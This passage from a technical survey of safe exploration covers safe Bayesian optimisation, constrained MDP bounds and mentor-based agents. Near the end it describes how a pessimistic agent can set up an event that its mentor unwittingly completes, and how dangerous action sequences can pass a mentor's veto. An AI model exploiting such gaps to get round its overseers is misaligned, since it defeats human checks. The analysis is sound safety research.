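The bound applies even to a learner that may use every safe dose from the start. Wang and colleagues give an algorithm that must certify each dose before using it, yet still nearly matches the bound when the differences between drugs are small. This works because toxicity is proportional to dose in their model, so the algorithm can learn about high doses from measurements at low ones. Suppose that μ = 1 and γ = 1, and that the learner has measured toxicity at a dose of 0.1 to within 0.05. It then knows μ to within 0.5. If its estimate is exactly right, it can be sure that μ is at most 1.5 and raise the dose to 0.67. If it measures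 toxicity there to within 0.025, and the estimate is again exact, it can raise the dose to 0.96. The algorithm drops a drug as soon as the largest effect that drug could have at a safe dose is below the effect another drug is sure to achieve.

The upper bound also contains a term for each drug that can be as large as 1/γ⁸, which is 100 million when γ is 0.1. The two bounds are therefore close only if the limit is not too small or the drugs are extremely similar.

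If the learner knows only that effect and toxicity rise with dose, it can't rule out a drug by testing safe doses alone, because the effect might jump just below the limit. Wang and colleagues therefore let the learner exceed the limit by a small amount, ε_safe. The smaller ε_safe is, the more measurements the learner needs. In simulations of this case, their algorithm needed about half as many measurements as SafeOpt, and neither tried an unsafe value (the safe values were all negative, so they are not literal doses). Sui and colleagues give a stopping rule for SafeOpt, although Wang and colleagues object that it has none. The rule is to stop when the upper and lower bounds on every expander and potential maximiser are within ε of each other, which guarantees only a nearly optimal choice.

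Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning with Safety Constraints*, allow measurements of one option to provide information about others, and require only that the final choice be safe. In their lower bound, the learner has to show that the best option is safe and that every other option is either unsafe or worse, whichever is easier to show. Suppose that the best option is safe by a margin of 0.5, a second is almost as good but exceeds the safety limit by 0.5, and a third exceeds the limit by only 0.01 but is worse by 0.5. When each measurement concerns only one option, the number of measurements is proportional to 1/0.5² + 1/0.5² + 1/0.5² = 12. The learner doesn't need to determine whether the third option is safe, which would contribute 1/0.01² = 10,000.

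Camilleri and colleagues present an algorithm that exploits this choice, although it does not always match the lower bound. They suspect that the bound is too low, because it describes a learner that already knows the answer and only has to verify it. They also prove that, in the worst case, finding the best safe option takes no more measurements than finding the best option without safety limits. This result depends on the learner being allowed to try unsafe options, since trying an option may be the quickest way to show that it is dangerous. A retailer comparing stocking plans can recover from an overfull warehouse, but an overdose may kill a patient. Camilleri and colleagues leave open the case in which every trial must be safe.

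### Certifying whole policies

A robot's behaviour often depends on thousands of parameters, too many for methods that keep an explicit list of safe settings. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea of a growing safe set to reinforcement learning in continuous environments. The learner knows the reward and safety cost of each action, but not how it will affect the environment. A policy counts as safe if its expected total safety cost per episode is at most a limit, d. Learning starts from a seed set of policies known to meet this limit, perhaps from a simulator or recorded demonstrations.

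ActSafe keeps a set of models of the environment that fit the data so far. It rates each policy by the greatest harm that any of these models predicts, and certifies new policies that are similar enough to a certified one. In the first phase, it ignores rewards and runs the certified policy that leads through the situations where the models' predictions are least certain. This reduces the uncertainty and allows more policies to be certified. In the second phase, it searches the certified policies for the one with the highest reward.

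As and colleagues prove that every policy the learner runs in the first phase is safe with high probability, and that the learner then finds a policy within ε of the best one it can reach in H expansions of the safe set. They believe this was the first result to combine safety with a bound on the number of episodes in this setting. The bound is again very large because it contains the factor (H + 1)·T⁶/ε² for episodes of T steps, which grows 64-fold when the episode length doubles.

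Each expansion can also be tiny. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, the cost of each step is at most 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the Lipschitz constants are 1. Under the theorem's similarity measure, two policies whose actions differ by only 0.00001 at every step could differ by about one unit in total cost. If a certified policy is one unit below the limit, the learner can therefore certify only policies almost identical to it.

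The practical version of ActSafe drops this measure and accepts any policy whose predicted cost stays within d under all current models. In two simulated balancing tasks with Gaussian process models, it learned for ten episodes without incurring any safety costs, but afterwards it earned less reward than less cautious methods. For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian processes with several neural networks and treated disagreement between them as uncertainty. The theorem does not cover this version, because nobody has shown that the networks' predictions always include the truth. In tests, this version broke the safety limit much less than earlier methods did, though in one case it earned slightly less reward.

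In the camera tasks, the learner first collected data for 200,000 steps without any penalty for unsafe behaviour. As and colleagues consider it impractical to keep an untrained network safe without prior knowledge, and they note that this period supplied less than 5% of all the data. They compare it to initial practice under supervision. Such practice is a reasonable substitute for a safe seed if it is possible, for example on a padded test track. Otherwise, the most dangerous part of learning happens before the method starts to protect the learner.

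### When the best option is out of reach

The main objection to this approach is that the best option may lie outside the safely reachable set. Suppose doses from 0 to 3 and from 6 to 10 are safe, the doses in between are harmful, and the seed is a dose of 1. No sequence of certified steps can cross the gap. If the best dose in the lower range yields a reward of 0.6 per step and the best in the upper range yields 1, a learner confined to the lower range collects at least 400,000 units less over a million steps than it would at the best dose.

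Sui and colleagues answer that no safe algorithm can promise to find the global optimum, so it is fair to compare the learner with the best reachable option instead. For any option outside R̄₀(S₀), there is a function that agrees with f everywhere inside this set and falls as steeply as L allows outside it. This function fits everything the learner could measure safely, yet it makes the chosen option unsafe. A learner that tries the option is gambling that the true function is different. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* likewise proves that its learner will never certify anything outside R̄₀(S₀).

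This answer is convincing for a learner whose only knowledge of f is its seed and slope bound. But the reachable set depends on those assumptions as well as on the environment. With L = 10 and options 0.25 apart, the learner in the first example stays at x = 0, although everything up to x = 2 is safe. Because it can reach no other option, this would be a complete success by the standard of a theorem about the best reachable option.

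More prior knowledge can enlarge the reachable set. With a second seed in the upper range of doses, SafeOpt could explore both sides of the gap without crossing it. SafeMDP could not, because it requires safe paths between all its seed states. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) defines an option as reachable if the Gaussian process would eventually certify it as uncertainty within the safe set is reduced. If the designer believes, for example, that an effect repeats at regular intervals and builds this into the Gaussian process, measurements on one side of a gap can certify options on the other. If that belief is wrong, the first trial across the gap could be fatal.

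## How much more data do safety constraints require in reinforcement learning?

### Limits on expected cost

A limit on expected total cost per episode, like the one in ActSafe, is the usual constraint in a constrained MDP. Each step brings a reward and a cost, both between 0 and 1, and each episode lasts H steps. The learner looks for the policy π that

maximises V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ τ,

where V_r(π) and V_c(π) are the expected total reward and the expected total cost of an episode, and τ is the limit. A policy is strictly safe if its expected cost is below τ. The slack ζ, or Slater constant, is the widest margin that any policy can keep:

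ζ = max (τ − V_c(π)).

If a robot may bump into things twice per episode on average, and its most careful policy causes 0.5 bumps, the slack is 1.5.

Such a limit permits rare disasters. Suppose episodes last 100 steps and the limit is 1. On one route, the robot scrapes a wall once in every episode, at a cost of 1. On another, it incurs no cost in 99% of episodes, but in the other 1% it falls down a shaft at the first step and incurs a cost of 1 on each of the 100 steps. Both routes have an expected cost of 1, so both satisfy the limit. A learner that takes the second route for 1,000 episodes never violates the constraint, but it falls ten times on average.

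To keep the chance of any fall in 1,000 episodes below 5%, the designer would have to lower the limit to about 0.005. Costs are never negative, so the slack can't exceed the limit and would also be at most about 0.005. Most of the bounds below get much worse as the slack shrinks.

### Three demands

Researchers use "safe" for three different requirements. The first applies only to the final policy, however much damage the learner did before finding it. The second limits the total violation, which is the amount by which the expected cost exceeds τ, summed over all K episodes of learning. The third and strictest is zero violation, meaning the expected cost must not exceed τ for any policy the learner runs, from the first episode onwards.

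Total violation depends on whether episodes below the limit can offset those above it. Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, describe a learner that alternates between one unit below the limit and one unit above it from episode to episode. After 100 episodes, its total violation is 0 if offsetting is allowed and 50 if only the excesses count. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, count only the excesses, because avoiding a collision doesn't repair an earlier crash.

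### A safe final policy

HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Safety Constraints*, let the final policy fall short of the best reward by ε and exceed each of N cost limits by ε. Their algorithm samples every action in every state equally often. It then considers all models of the environment that fit the samples, and picks the policy and model that together give the highest reward within the limits. It can't rely on the best-fitting model alone, because in that model there may be no policy that meets the limits. With S states and A actions, the algorithm needs

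(256/ε²)·S²·A·H³·ln(12(N + 2)SAH/δ)

samples in total. The number of limits appears only inside the logarithm, so extra limits are cheap. With ten states, four actions, ten steps, ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, going from one limit to 100 raises the total by 28%, from about 129 billion samples to 165 billion.

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, reduced the factor S² to S. They use a discount factor γ instead of a fixed episode length, so 1/(1 − γ) plays the role of H. If the final policy may exceed the limit by ε, the number of samples is, up to constants and logarithms,

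SA/((1 − γ)³ε²),

which is the same as for an MDP without constraints. If the final policy must satisfy the limit exactly, the number is

SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²),

and they prove that no algorithm can do substantially better. The second number is 1/((1 − γ)ζ)² times the first, and (1 − γ)ζ is the slack as a share of the largest possible total cost. A slack of 10% of that maximum therefore means about 100 times as much data, and a slack of 1% about 10,000 times as much.

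The slack ζ matters because a learner that has estimated costs only to within an error e must aim for a cost of τ − e to be sure of meeting the limit τ. If the best policy has a cost of exactly τ, the learner can reach τ − e by switching to the safest policy with probability e/ζ. With total rewards and costs on a scale from 0 to 1, this lowers the reward by up to e/ζ. To lose no more than ε, the learner must estimate costs to within εζ instead of ε, which takes 1/ζ² times as many samples. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) tightens the limit in this way, by εζ/32, and obtains the same factor of 1/(ε²ζ²) for learners judged on their long-run average reward. When there are several limits, *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) defines the slack as the largest margin by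 which a single policy can satisfy all of them at once.

Both the 2020 formula and the bounds of Vaswani and colleagues assume a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action on request. Each request, which Vaswani and colleagues call a query, is a trial that can't hurt anybody. The bounds therefore measure how much data the learner needs, not how many accidents it has. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues point out that outside a simulator some states may be unsafe to sample often, and also give an algorithm that learns from ordinary episodes.

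*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) shows that learning without a simulator takes about as much data as learning with one. The learner needs about SAH³/ε² episodes if the final policy may exceed the limit by ε, and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) if the policy must stay within the limit. For the small problem above, with a slack ζ of 1, that is 4 million and 400 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. These episodes take place in the real environment, and some of the policies tried may exceed the limit because the algorithm deliberately underestimates costs while exploring.

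### Little violation in total

Many algorithms assume that unfamiliar actions are rewarding and unlikely to violate the constraints until the data show otherwise. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) lists five such algorithms, whose bounds on regret and total violation both grow as √K, where K is the number of episodes. This growth may be acceptable when the constraint limits electricity use, but not when it limits injuries.

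If an adversary chooses new costs in every episode, no algorithm can keep both regret and violation sublinear, according to a 2009 result cited in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (2024). The positive results therefore assume that costs follow a fixed distribution.

If some strictly safe policy exists, the total violation can stay below a constant, even when the learner doesn't know the policy. Liu and colleagues achieve this by tightening the limit at the start and gradually relaxing it. However, their learner has to know what cost a strictly safe policy can achieve, and their measure lets episodes below the limit offset those above it. Stradi and colleagues remove both restrictions. Their learner first spends a limited number of episodes finding a strictly safe policy, then uses it to stay within the limit. The violation from the search can still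 be large because its bound grows as 1/ζ⁴, where ζ is the slack, so reducing the slack from 0.5 to 0.1 makes the bound 625 times as large. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also confines all violations to an initial estimation phase.

### Zero violation from the first episode

A learner that must never exceed the limit needs somewhere to start. Liu and colleagues give it one strictly safe policy with a known expected cost c⁰, which is a safe seed consisting of a single policy. Let d = τ − c⁰ be the margin of this policy. Their method is optimistic about rewards and pessimistic about costs. In every episode it does the following:

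1. From the episodes so far, estimate the transition probabilities and the average reward and cost of every action in every state. Each estimate has an uncertainty β, which shrinks as 1/√N after N visits.
2. Raise every cost estimate by (1 + HS)β. With high probability, the total computed from these raised costs is at least the true expected cost of any policy.
3. Raise every reward estimate by a larger multiple of β. This encourages exploration and makes up for good policies that the raised costs exclude.
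4. Compute the cost of the known policy from the raised costs. If it is at least (τ + c⁰)/2, run the known policy.
5. Otherwise, take all policies whose raised cost is at most τ and run the one with the highest raised reward.

Liu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this learner never runs a policy above the limit. Its regret grows at most as (H³/d)·√(S³AK), ignoring logarithms and a term that doesn't grow with K. Halving d, the known policy's margin below the limit, therefore doubles the main part of the bound.

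The learner may have to wait a very long time before it can explore. Consider again ten states, four actions and ten steps per episode, with a cost limit of 2, a known policy with a cost of 1, a billion episodes and 95% confidence. Even if the known policy always follows the same path and the cost estimates are exact, the learner repeats that policy for about 142 million episodes before step 4 allows it to try another policy.

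The method needs not only the strictly safe policy but also the cost of every step, including costs that in practice may become visible only much later. It also needs a reset after every episode, which is impossible if a fall down the shaft destroys the robot.

Stradi and colleagues extend zero violation to tasks in which an adversary changes the rewards between episodes. They cite a proof that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can combine zero violation with sublinear regret, even in a simple bandit problem. They consider a known safe policy a mild requirement, because many systems have a "do-nothing" policy that breaks no limits. However, doing nothing is not always safe, for example in a car already on the motorway.

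Their algorithm, S-OPS, tosses a biased coin before each episode to decide whether to run the known policy or a promising new one. If w is the pessimistic estimate of the new policy's cost, and w is above the limit, the algorithm runs the known policy with probability

λ = (w − τ)/(w − c⁰).

With a limit of 2, a known policy with expected cost 1 and a new policy whose expected cost may be as high as 5, λ is 3/4. The average cost is then at most 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2, which meets the limit. But the learner runs the new policy in about one episode in four, and its expected cost may be two and a half times the limit. The guarantee of zero violation "in every episode" holds only on average over the coin toss, which is a second way it can permit serious accidents.

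A learner that starts with a barely safe policy can explore only rarely, because the coin nearly always selects the known policy. In *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Zuo and Stradi (2026) therefore have the learner look for a safer starting policy first. Their algorithm, MA-OPS, estimates the slack optimistically and the current candidate's margin pessimistically, and uses the same coin toss to stay within the limit. It stops searching when the candidate's margin is at least half the estimated slack, then runs S-OPS with the new policy. The table compares the bounds for a million episodes, a starting margin of 0.01 and a slack of 0.1, leaving out constants, logarithms and the size of the problem.

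| Method | Regret bound | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| S-OPS, original analysis | √K/d² | 10,000,000 |
| S-OPS, analysis of 2026 | √K/d | 100,000 |
| MA-OPS | √K/ζ + 1/(dζ) | 11,000 |

Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm with zero violation can improve on the last row by more than logarithmic factors. The term 1/(dζ) arises because the learner starts with a poor policy. In their proof, two actions look attractive, but only one is safe, and the learner doesn't know which. Until it finds out, it may give these actions a total probability of only about d/ζ, or 10% in the example. Each use of one provides information of order ζ², or 0.01, so an episode provides about dζ, or 0.001, on average. The learner therefore has to stay with its poor starting policy for about 1,000 episodes.

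### Exploring before the reward is known

A designer may want a robot to learn its surroundings before deciding what it should do there. In reward-free reinforcement learning, the learner first explores without a reward signal, and must afterwards be able to compute a nearly optimal policy for any reward. This requires knowledge of the whole environment. Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*, prove that under certain conditions a safety limit adds almost nothing to the amount of data required, even for this task.

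Their method, SWEET, starts with a strictly safe policy and the safety cost of every action, but has to learn where actions lead. Like the method of Liu and colleagues, it builds a set of policies that are safe even on a pessimistic estimate. It repeatedly runs the policy in this set for which its model is most uncertain, and stops when the remaining uncertainty is small enough.

SWEET also has to learn about policies that it isn't allowed to run, since a later task may come with a different limit. It does so by mixing them with a known safe policy. Suppose that total costs lie between 0 and 1, the limit is 0.3, the known policy has a cost of 0.2 and a forbidden policy has a cost of 0.7. Running the forbidden policy in one episode out of five and the known policy in the others gives an average cost of 0.3, so this mixture is allowed. Huang and colleagues design their measure of uncertainty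 so that its value for the mixture is at least a fifth of its value for the forbidden policy. Once the uncertainty is below some low level for every safe mixture, it is therefore at most five times that level for the forbidden policy.

Without constraints, the number of exploration episodes is of order HS²A/ε², ignoring logarithms. If the limit applies only during exploration, SWEET needs at most about

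(HS²A/ζ²)·(1/ε² + 1/d²)

episodes, where d is again the margin of the known policy. If the final policy must also satisfy a limit with the same slack, 1/ε² becomes 1/(ε²ζ²). "Nearly no additional" therefore means that the extra cost is a constant factor when the slack and the margin are fixed. That factor can be enormous, as the table shows for ε = 0.05.

| Slack ζ | Margin d of the known policy | Extra factor, limit on exploration only | Extra factor, limit on the final policy too |
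|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 200 | 10,100 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | about 1 million | about 100 million |

These factors compare upper bounds, so the real difference could be smaller. The first row supports the paper's title reasonably well. But if a cost of 1 stands for a fatal accident and the designer accepts a risk of one in a thousand per episode, the slack is at most 0.001, and the factor for exploration alone is at least a million. In this theory, safe exploration requires little extra data when the limit is loose, which it seldom is when accidents are fatal.

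### When every step counts

Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, replace the limit on an episode's expected cost with a limit on every state that the learner enters. If c(s) is the cost of state s, the violation over T = HK steps is the sum of

max(c(s) − τ, 0)

over all the states visited, so a cheap step can't offset an expensive one. The learner knows no safe policy at the start and gets only a noisy reading of the cost when it enters a state. Xiong and colleagues prove that if an algorithm's expected regret is at most HK/24 in every MDP, there is an MDP in which its expected violation is of order √(ST) or more. Every algorithm that guarantees sublinear regret meets this condition once K is large enough.

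A rough calculation gives the same rate. With S = 10 states and T = 1,000,000 steps, the learner can visit each state about 100,000 times. If the cost readings have a standard deviation of 1, it can estimate each state's cost to within about 0.003. A state that exceeds the limit by 0.003 is hard to distinguish from a safe one, and the learner can't avoid all such states without giving up too much reward when they are safe. If it spends all million steps in states that exceed the limit by this amount, the total violation is about 3,200, which is √(ST).

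The violation in this calculation is the sum of a great many tiny excesses, none of them catastrophic. When every unsafe state exceeds the limit by at least g, the algorithm of Xiong and colleagues has a total violation of order S/g + S²AH², which, apart from logarithmic factors, no longer grows with the total number of steps. The algorithm works backwards from unsafe states to actions that might lead to them, much as the barrier function of Castellano and colleagues does. But it starts by assuming that every action is safe, and corrects this only when an action leads to a state that it hasn't led to before. With ten states, four actions and ten steps per episode, there can be up to 4,000 of these new transitions, and each can cause violations for the rest of the episode. If one of the unsafe states were fatal, the first new transition could end the learning.

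Avoiding unsafe states can also make it harder to earn reward. Xiong and colleagues construct problems in which a learner that ignores safety can keep its regret to about T^(1/4). On at least one of these problems, any learner whose violation is at most of order √T has regret of at least order √(HST) compared with the best safe policy.

This lower bound and the SWEET theorem look contradictory, but they concern different problems.

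| | SWEET | Step-wise lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Known at the start | A strictly safe policy and all costs | No safe policy and no costs |
| Limit applies to | The expected total cost of an episode | The cost of each state entered |
| What the result bounds | The number of exploration episodes | The total violation |

Suppose SWEET runs a mixture that enters a dangerous state in 1% of episodes and keeps the average cost within the limit. After 100,000 episodes, it has entered the state about 1,000 times with zero violation by its own measure, but each visit adds to the total under the step-wise measure. The step-wise measure therefore penalises the occasional visits that let SWEET learn about dangerous states.

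Even with a safe policy, the step-wise learner would still face this difficulty, because any departure from that policy might lead to an unsafe state. Wei and colleagues review two earlier methods that keep every step safe with high probability. One requires a known safe action for every state, and the other requires a known set of safe transitions. Both also assume that costs depend linearly on known features, so measurements of safe actions help predict the costs of untried ones, as in SafeOpt.

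Wei and colleagues drop the assumption that some safe actions are known and prove that violation must then grow at least as fast as √(HK). Their algorithm explores aggressively early on, trying actions that look unsafe to learn which ones to avoid later. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) also permits violations during exploration and limits their total size. It requires only that a safe policy exists from the initial state, and the learner need not know that policy. These methods suit systems that can tolerate early mistakes, such as a network that may briefly exceed its power limit.

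## What can an agent with a prior and a mentor guarantee?

When an early mistake could be fatal and nobody can write down a safe policy, a learner may still have a mentor who already does the task. It can copy the mentor until it knows enough to act alone. To decide when that is, it can start with a prior over possible worlds and mentors, and ask for help when the possibilities it has not yet ruled out differ in an important way.

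### Delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives what she believes is the first regret bound for a learner that relies on a mentor to avoid traps and never gets a reset. At each step, the learner either acts or "delegates" (queries the mentor). When it delegates, the mentor acts in its place, and the learner sees the action and the next state.

The learner starts with N equally likely hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis specifies where every action leads and how the mentor behaves in every state. There are finitely many states and actions, and the learner knows the reward of each state. The mentor must be "ε-sane", which means it never takes an action that destroys long-term value and, in every state, it takes some long-term optimal action with probability above ε. Within these limits, it may waste any amount of time.

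The learner works in intervals of T steps:

1. At the start of an interval, draw one hypothesis at random, weighted by the current probabilities, and adopt a policy that is optimal under it.
2. Before each action, check the remaining hypotheses. If the mentor might take this action under all of them, take it. If the mentor would never take it under at least one of them, delegate.
3. Update the probabilities after each step, and permanently discard any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η.

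If the learner discards its current hypothesis, then for the rest of the interval it takes any action that passes the check, and delegates to the mentor when no action passes.

The first step is Thompson sampling, which by itself would eventually lead the learner into a trap. The check in step 2 prevents this. The mentor never enters a trap, so an action the mentor might take under the true hypothesis cannot lead to one. The learner is therefore safe as long as it has not discarded the true hypothesis.

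Suppose a machine has three unlabelled buttons. One earns 1 per press, one does nothing, and one wrecks the machine, so there are six hypotheses about which is which. The mentor presses the useful button with probability p and the idle one otherwise. At first, every button is fatal under two of the hypotheses, so the learner has to delegate to the mentor. It cannot identify the useful button until the mentor presses it, which takes 1/p queries on average. After that, it presses the button itself. If p is one half, the learner needs two queries on average and then earns twice as much per step as its mentor.

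### The regret bound and why it holds

Kosoy uses a discount factor γ and scales total reward to lie between 0 and 1. If γ is close enough to 1, the regret under every hypothesis is at most

C·[N⁶·ln N·(1/ε + A)·(t̄ + 1)]^(1/4)·(1 − γ)^(1/4),

where A is the number of actions, C is an unspecified constant, and t̄ measures how many steps' worth of reward a recoverable mistake can cost, averaged over the hypotheses. If rewards simply add up over a horizon of H = 1/(1 − γ) steps, this regret grows as H^(3/4), while the number of queries grows as H^(1/4). A horizon 10,000 times as long therefore allows 1,000 times as much regret but only ten times as many queries.

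The bound comes from adding up four losses. Up to the constant C, regret averaged over the hypotheses is at most

ηN + t̄/T + √((1 − γ)·T·ln N/η) + (1 − γ)·T·ln N·(1/ε + A)/η².

The first term covers the risk that the learner discards the true hypothesis, which happens with probability at most η(N − 1). The second covers recoverable mistakes that leave the learner in a poor position at the end of an interval.

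The third term is the reward the learner loses by acting on a wrong hypothesis. The learner gains information if the rewards differ from those the hypothesis predicts, and its policy is as good as the best one if the rewards would be the same whichever hypothesis were true. It can gain at most ln N units of information in total, which limits how much it can lose this way.

The last term comes from queries. The learner typically delegates when the mentor would take the proposed action with a probability above ε under one remaining hypothesis and would never take it under another. Both hypotheses have a probability of at least η, so the mentor's choice provides information of order ηε, and the learner needs at most about ln N/(ηε) queries. With ten hypotheses, η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, Kosoy's exact formula gives at most about 6,060 queries on average, however long the learner runs, and a chance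 of at most 9% of discarding the true hypothesis. The average excludes what happens after the true hypothesis is discarded. Reducing η to 0.001 lowers the limit on this risk to 0.9% but raises the limit on queries tenfold.

Kosoy lets η shrink as the horizon grows, so the chance of entering a trap goes to zero. Total regret still grows, but more slowly than the horizon. The bound is very loose. With ten hypotheses, four actions, ε = 0.1, t̄ = 1 and C = 1, it falls below 10% of the maximum reward only once the horizon reaches about 640 billion steps. With 100 hypotheses, the horizon would have to be two million times as long.

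### Two objections

Kosoy developed these ideas in forum posts. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner does not see the rewards, and the mentor favours better actions but takes every action, even a fatal one, with some probability. A commenter named Tom objected that an agent with a positive probability p of entering a trap loses an amount of order pt over t steps, so its regret grows linearly with t.

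Kosoy replied that this is true of a single policy judged over longer and longer periods. In her setting, the learner's and mentor's policies both depend on the discount rate, which sets a horizon t. The probability p(t) of entering a trap goes to zero as t grows. For example, if p(t) is 1/√t, the expected loss over a million steps is on the order of 1,000.

The reply answers the mathematical point but requires a very careful mentor. In Kosoy's example, which resembles the three buttons, the learner delegates on the order of t^(2/3) times, and the mentor's chance of taking the fatal action must fall faster than e^(−t^(2/3)). For t = 1,000, that expression is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. People are not that careful, and choosing a longer horizon does not make them more careful. The 2019 paper avoids this problem by assuming that the mentor never enters a trap, so only the learner's settings have to depend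 on the discount rate.

Michael Cohen raised a different objection in a comment on Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (2017), which contains an earlier version of the theorem. He quoted a line from a proof that discards all states the learner cannot reach from its starting state. Since this might leave only one state, he suspected that the result applied only to ergodic MDPs, where every mistake is recoverable. The thread contains no reply.

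The objection seems mistaken, because the quoted line removes only states the learner can never enter, which cannot trap it. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes Kosoy's 2019 result as a regret bound for non-ergodic MDPs.

The 2017 post also covers "corrupt" states, in which neither the rewards nor the mentor's advice can be trusted. The result assumes that the mentor never moves from an uncorrupted state to a corrupt one. Kosoy calls this unrealistic for human mentors, because it means they can already avoid every catastrophe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported the work, says in its 2019 announcement *New paper* that another variant lets the learner mitigate catastrophes that its mentor could not mitigate alone.

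### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter's agent has a prior over a countable, possibly infinite, set of world-models. The models need not have a finite number of states, and their predictions may depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent takes models in order from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds a chosen level β, and treats those models as plausible. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case value, meaning the policy's lowest value under any plausible model.

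The cleaning robot might have these beliefs:

| World-model | Probability | Value of sweeping the edge | Value of keeping clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry floor | 0.90 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Damp floor | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Crumbling edge | 0.04 | 0 | 0.9 |

With β = 0.95, the first two models are enough, and the robot sweeps the edge because the worst-case value of sweeping under them is 0.95. With β = 0.97, it also has to consider the model in which the edge crumbles, so it stays away from the edge. An ordinary Bayesian agent would sweep, because the average value of sweeping is 0.957.

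A pessimistic agent does not explore by itself, so it needs a rule for querying the mentor. At each step, it randomly draws a world-model and a model of the mentor according to their current probabilities, and calculates the value X that this mentor would achieve in this world. It queries the real mentor if X exceeds Y, the agent's own best worst-case value, by more than a random positive amount, such as one drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. It also queries whenever Y is 0. Suppose β = 0.97 and the robot is sure that its mentor would sweep the edge. Y is then 0.9. The chance of a query is 5% if the robot draws the dry floor, 2.5% if it draws the damp floor and 0 if it draws the crumbling edge. Overall, the chance is about 4.7%.

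Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually at least matches the value of the mentor's, while the probability that the agent queries the mentor goes to zero. This is because every model that keeps a high probability eventually predicts the effects of the agent's behaviour correctly. If the mentor might still do better, the agent keeps asking and finds out whether it does. The theorem gives no rate. Like asymptotic optimality, it concerns only the value attainable from the agent's current position, so an agent in a trap would still satisfy it.

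The protection comes from a second theorem. Let E be any event that has not happened yet. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c·w),

the agent is never the first to make E happen. Here w is the prior probability of the true world-model. The constant c compares this with the prior probability of a second model, which matches the true one until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. The designer does not have to define E or even think of it, but the agent's set of models must be rich enough to contain this second model.

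Until E happens, the two models predict the same observations, so the second model's probability stays at c times the first's. If the second model's probability is above 1 − β, it must be among the plausible models, because the models left out have a total probability below 1 − β. In that case, making E happen has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent prefers any policy with a positive worst-case value and queries the mentor if no such policy exists. The true model's probability can fall as evidence comes in, but the chance that it ever falls to 1/k of its prior value is at most 1/k, which gives the bound.

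If w is 0.001 and c is 0.01, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.9999999. For events that take a long program to describe, c is smaller and β must be even higher. The theorem also applies to harmless and useful events. If nobody has ever opened a certain window, a sufficiently pessimistic robot will probably leave it to the mentor to open it first. The second model resembles the threatening environment behind Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior.

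Another example from Cohen and Hutter shows a gap in this protection. The mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between "heads", which gives a reward of 1, and "tails", which gives one half. However high β is, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. An observer testing whether the choices come from a fair coin will therefore eventually be 99% sure that they don't, which would be unlikely if the mentor made every choice. If the agent's models can represent this test, the safety theorem implies that a very pessimistic agent probably leaves the choice that brings the observer to 99% to the mentor. The agent can thus set up an event that the mentor alone would rarely have caused, and an ordinary action by the mentor can then complete it.

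### Exploring only through the mentor

Cohen and colleagues, who proved that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated, also propose an alternative called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to its mentor. Mentee is more likely to hand over control when it expects the mentor's next actions to change its beliefs about the world and the mentor more. It considers periods of different lengths, because some facts come to light only after several steps. Its priors over the world and the mentor both have finite entropy, which limits how much there is to learn, so the probability of handing over control goes to zero. In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as its mentor. In a simple simulated environment with irreversible actions and a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents.

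The mentor protects Mentee from reckless exploration, but not from gambles that look good on average. When Mentee acts alone, it maximises expected reward, so with the beliefs in the table above, it would sweep the edge despite a 4% chance that the edge is crumbling.

A mentor could instead watch the agent and veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues consider this better if the mentor can recognise the danger, because it interferes less with a successful agent. But a complicated sequence of actions may be dangerous in a way the mentor cannot see. The mentor might approve such a sequence, even though they would probably never think of it if asked to act themselves.

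### Imitation without rewards

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) studies an agent that receives no rewards and only tries to act as its mentor would. Earlier theory on imitation assumed that the environment restarts, as if a driving agent got a new car after every crash, but this agent has a single run.

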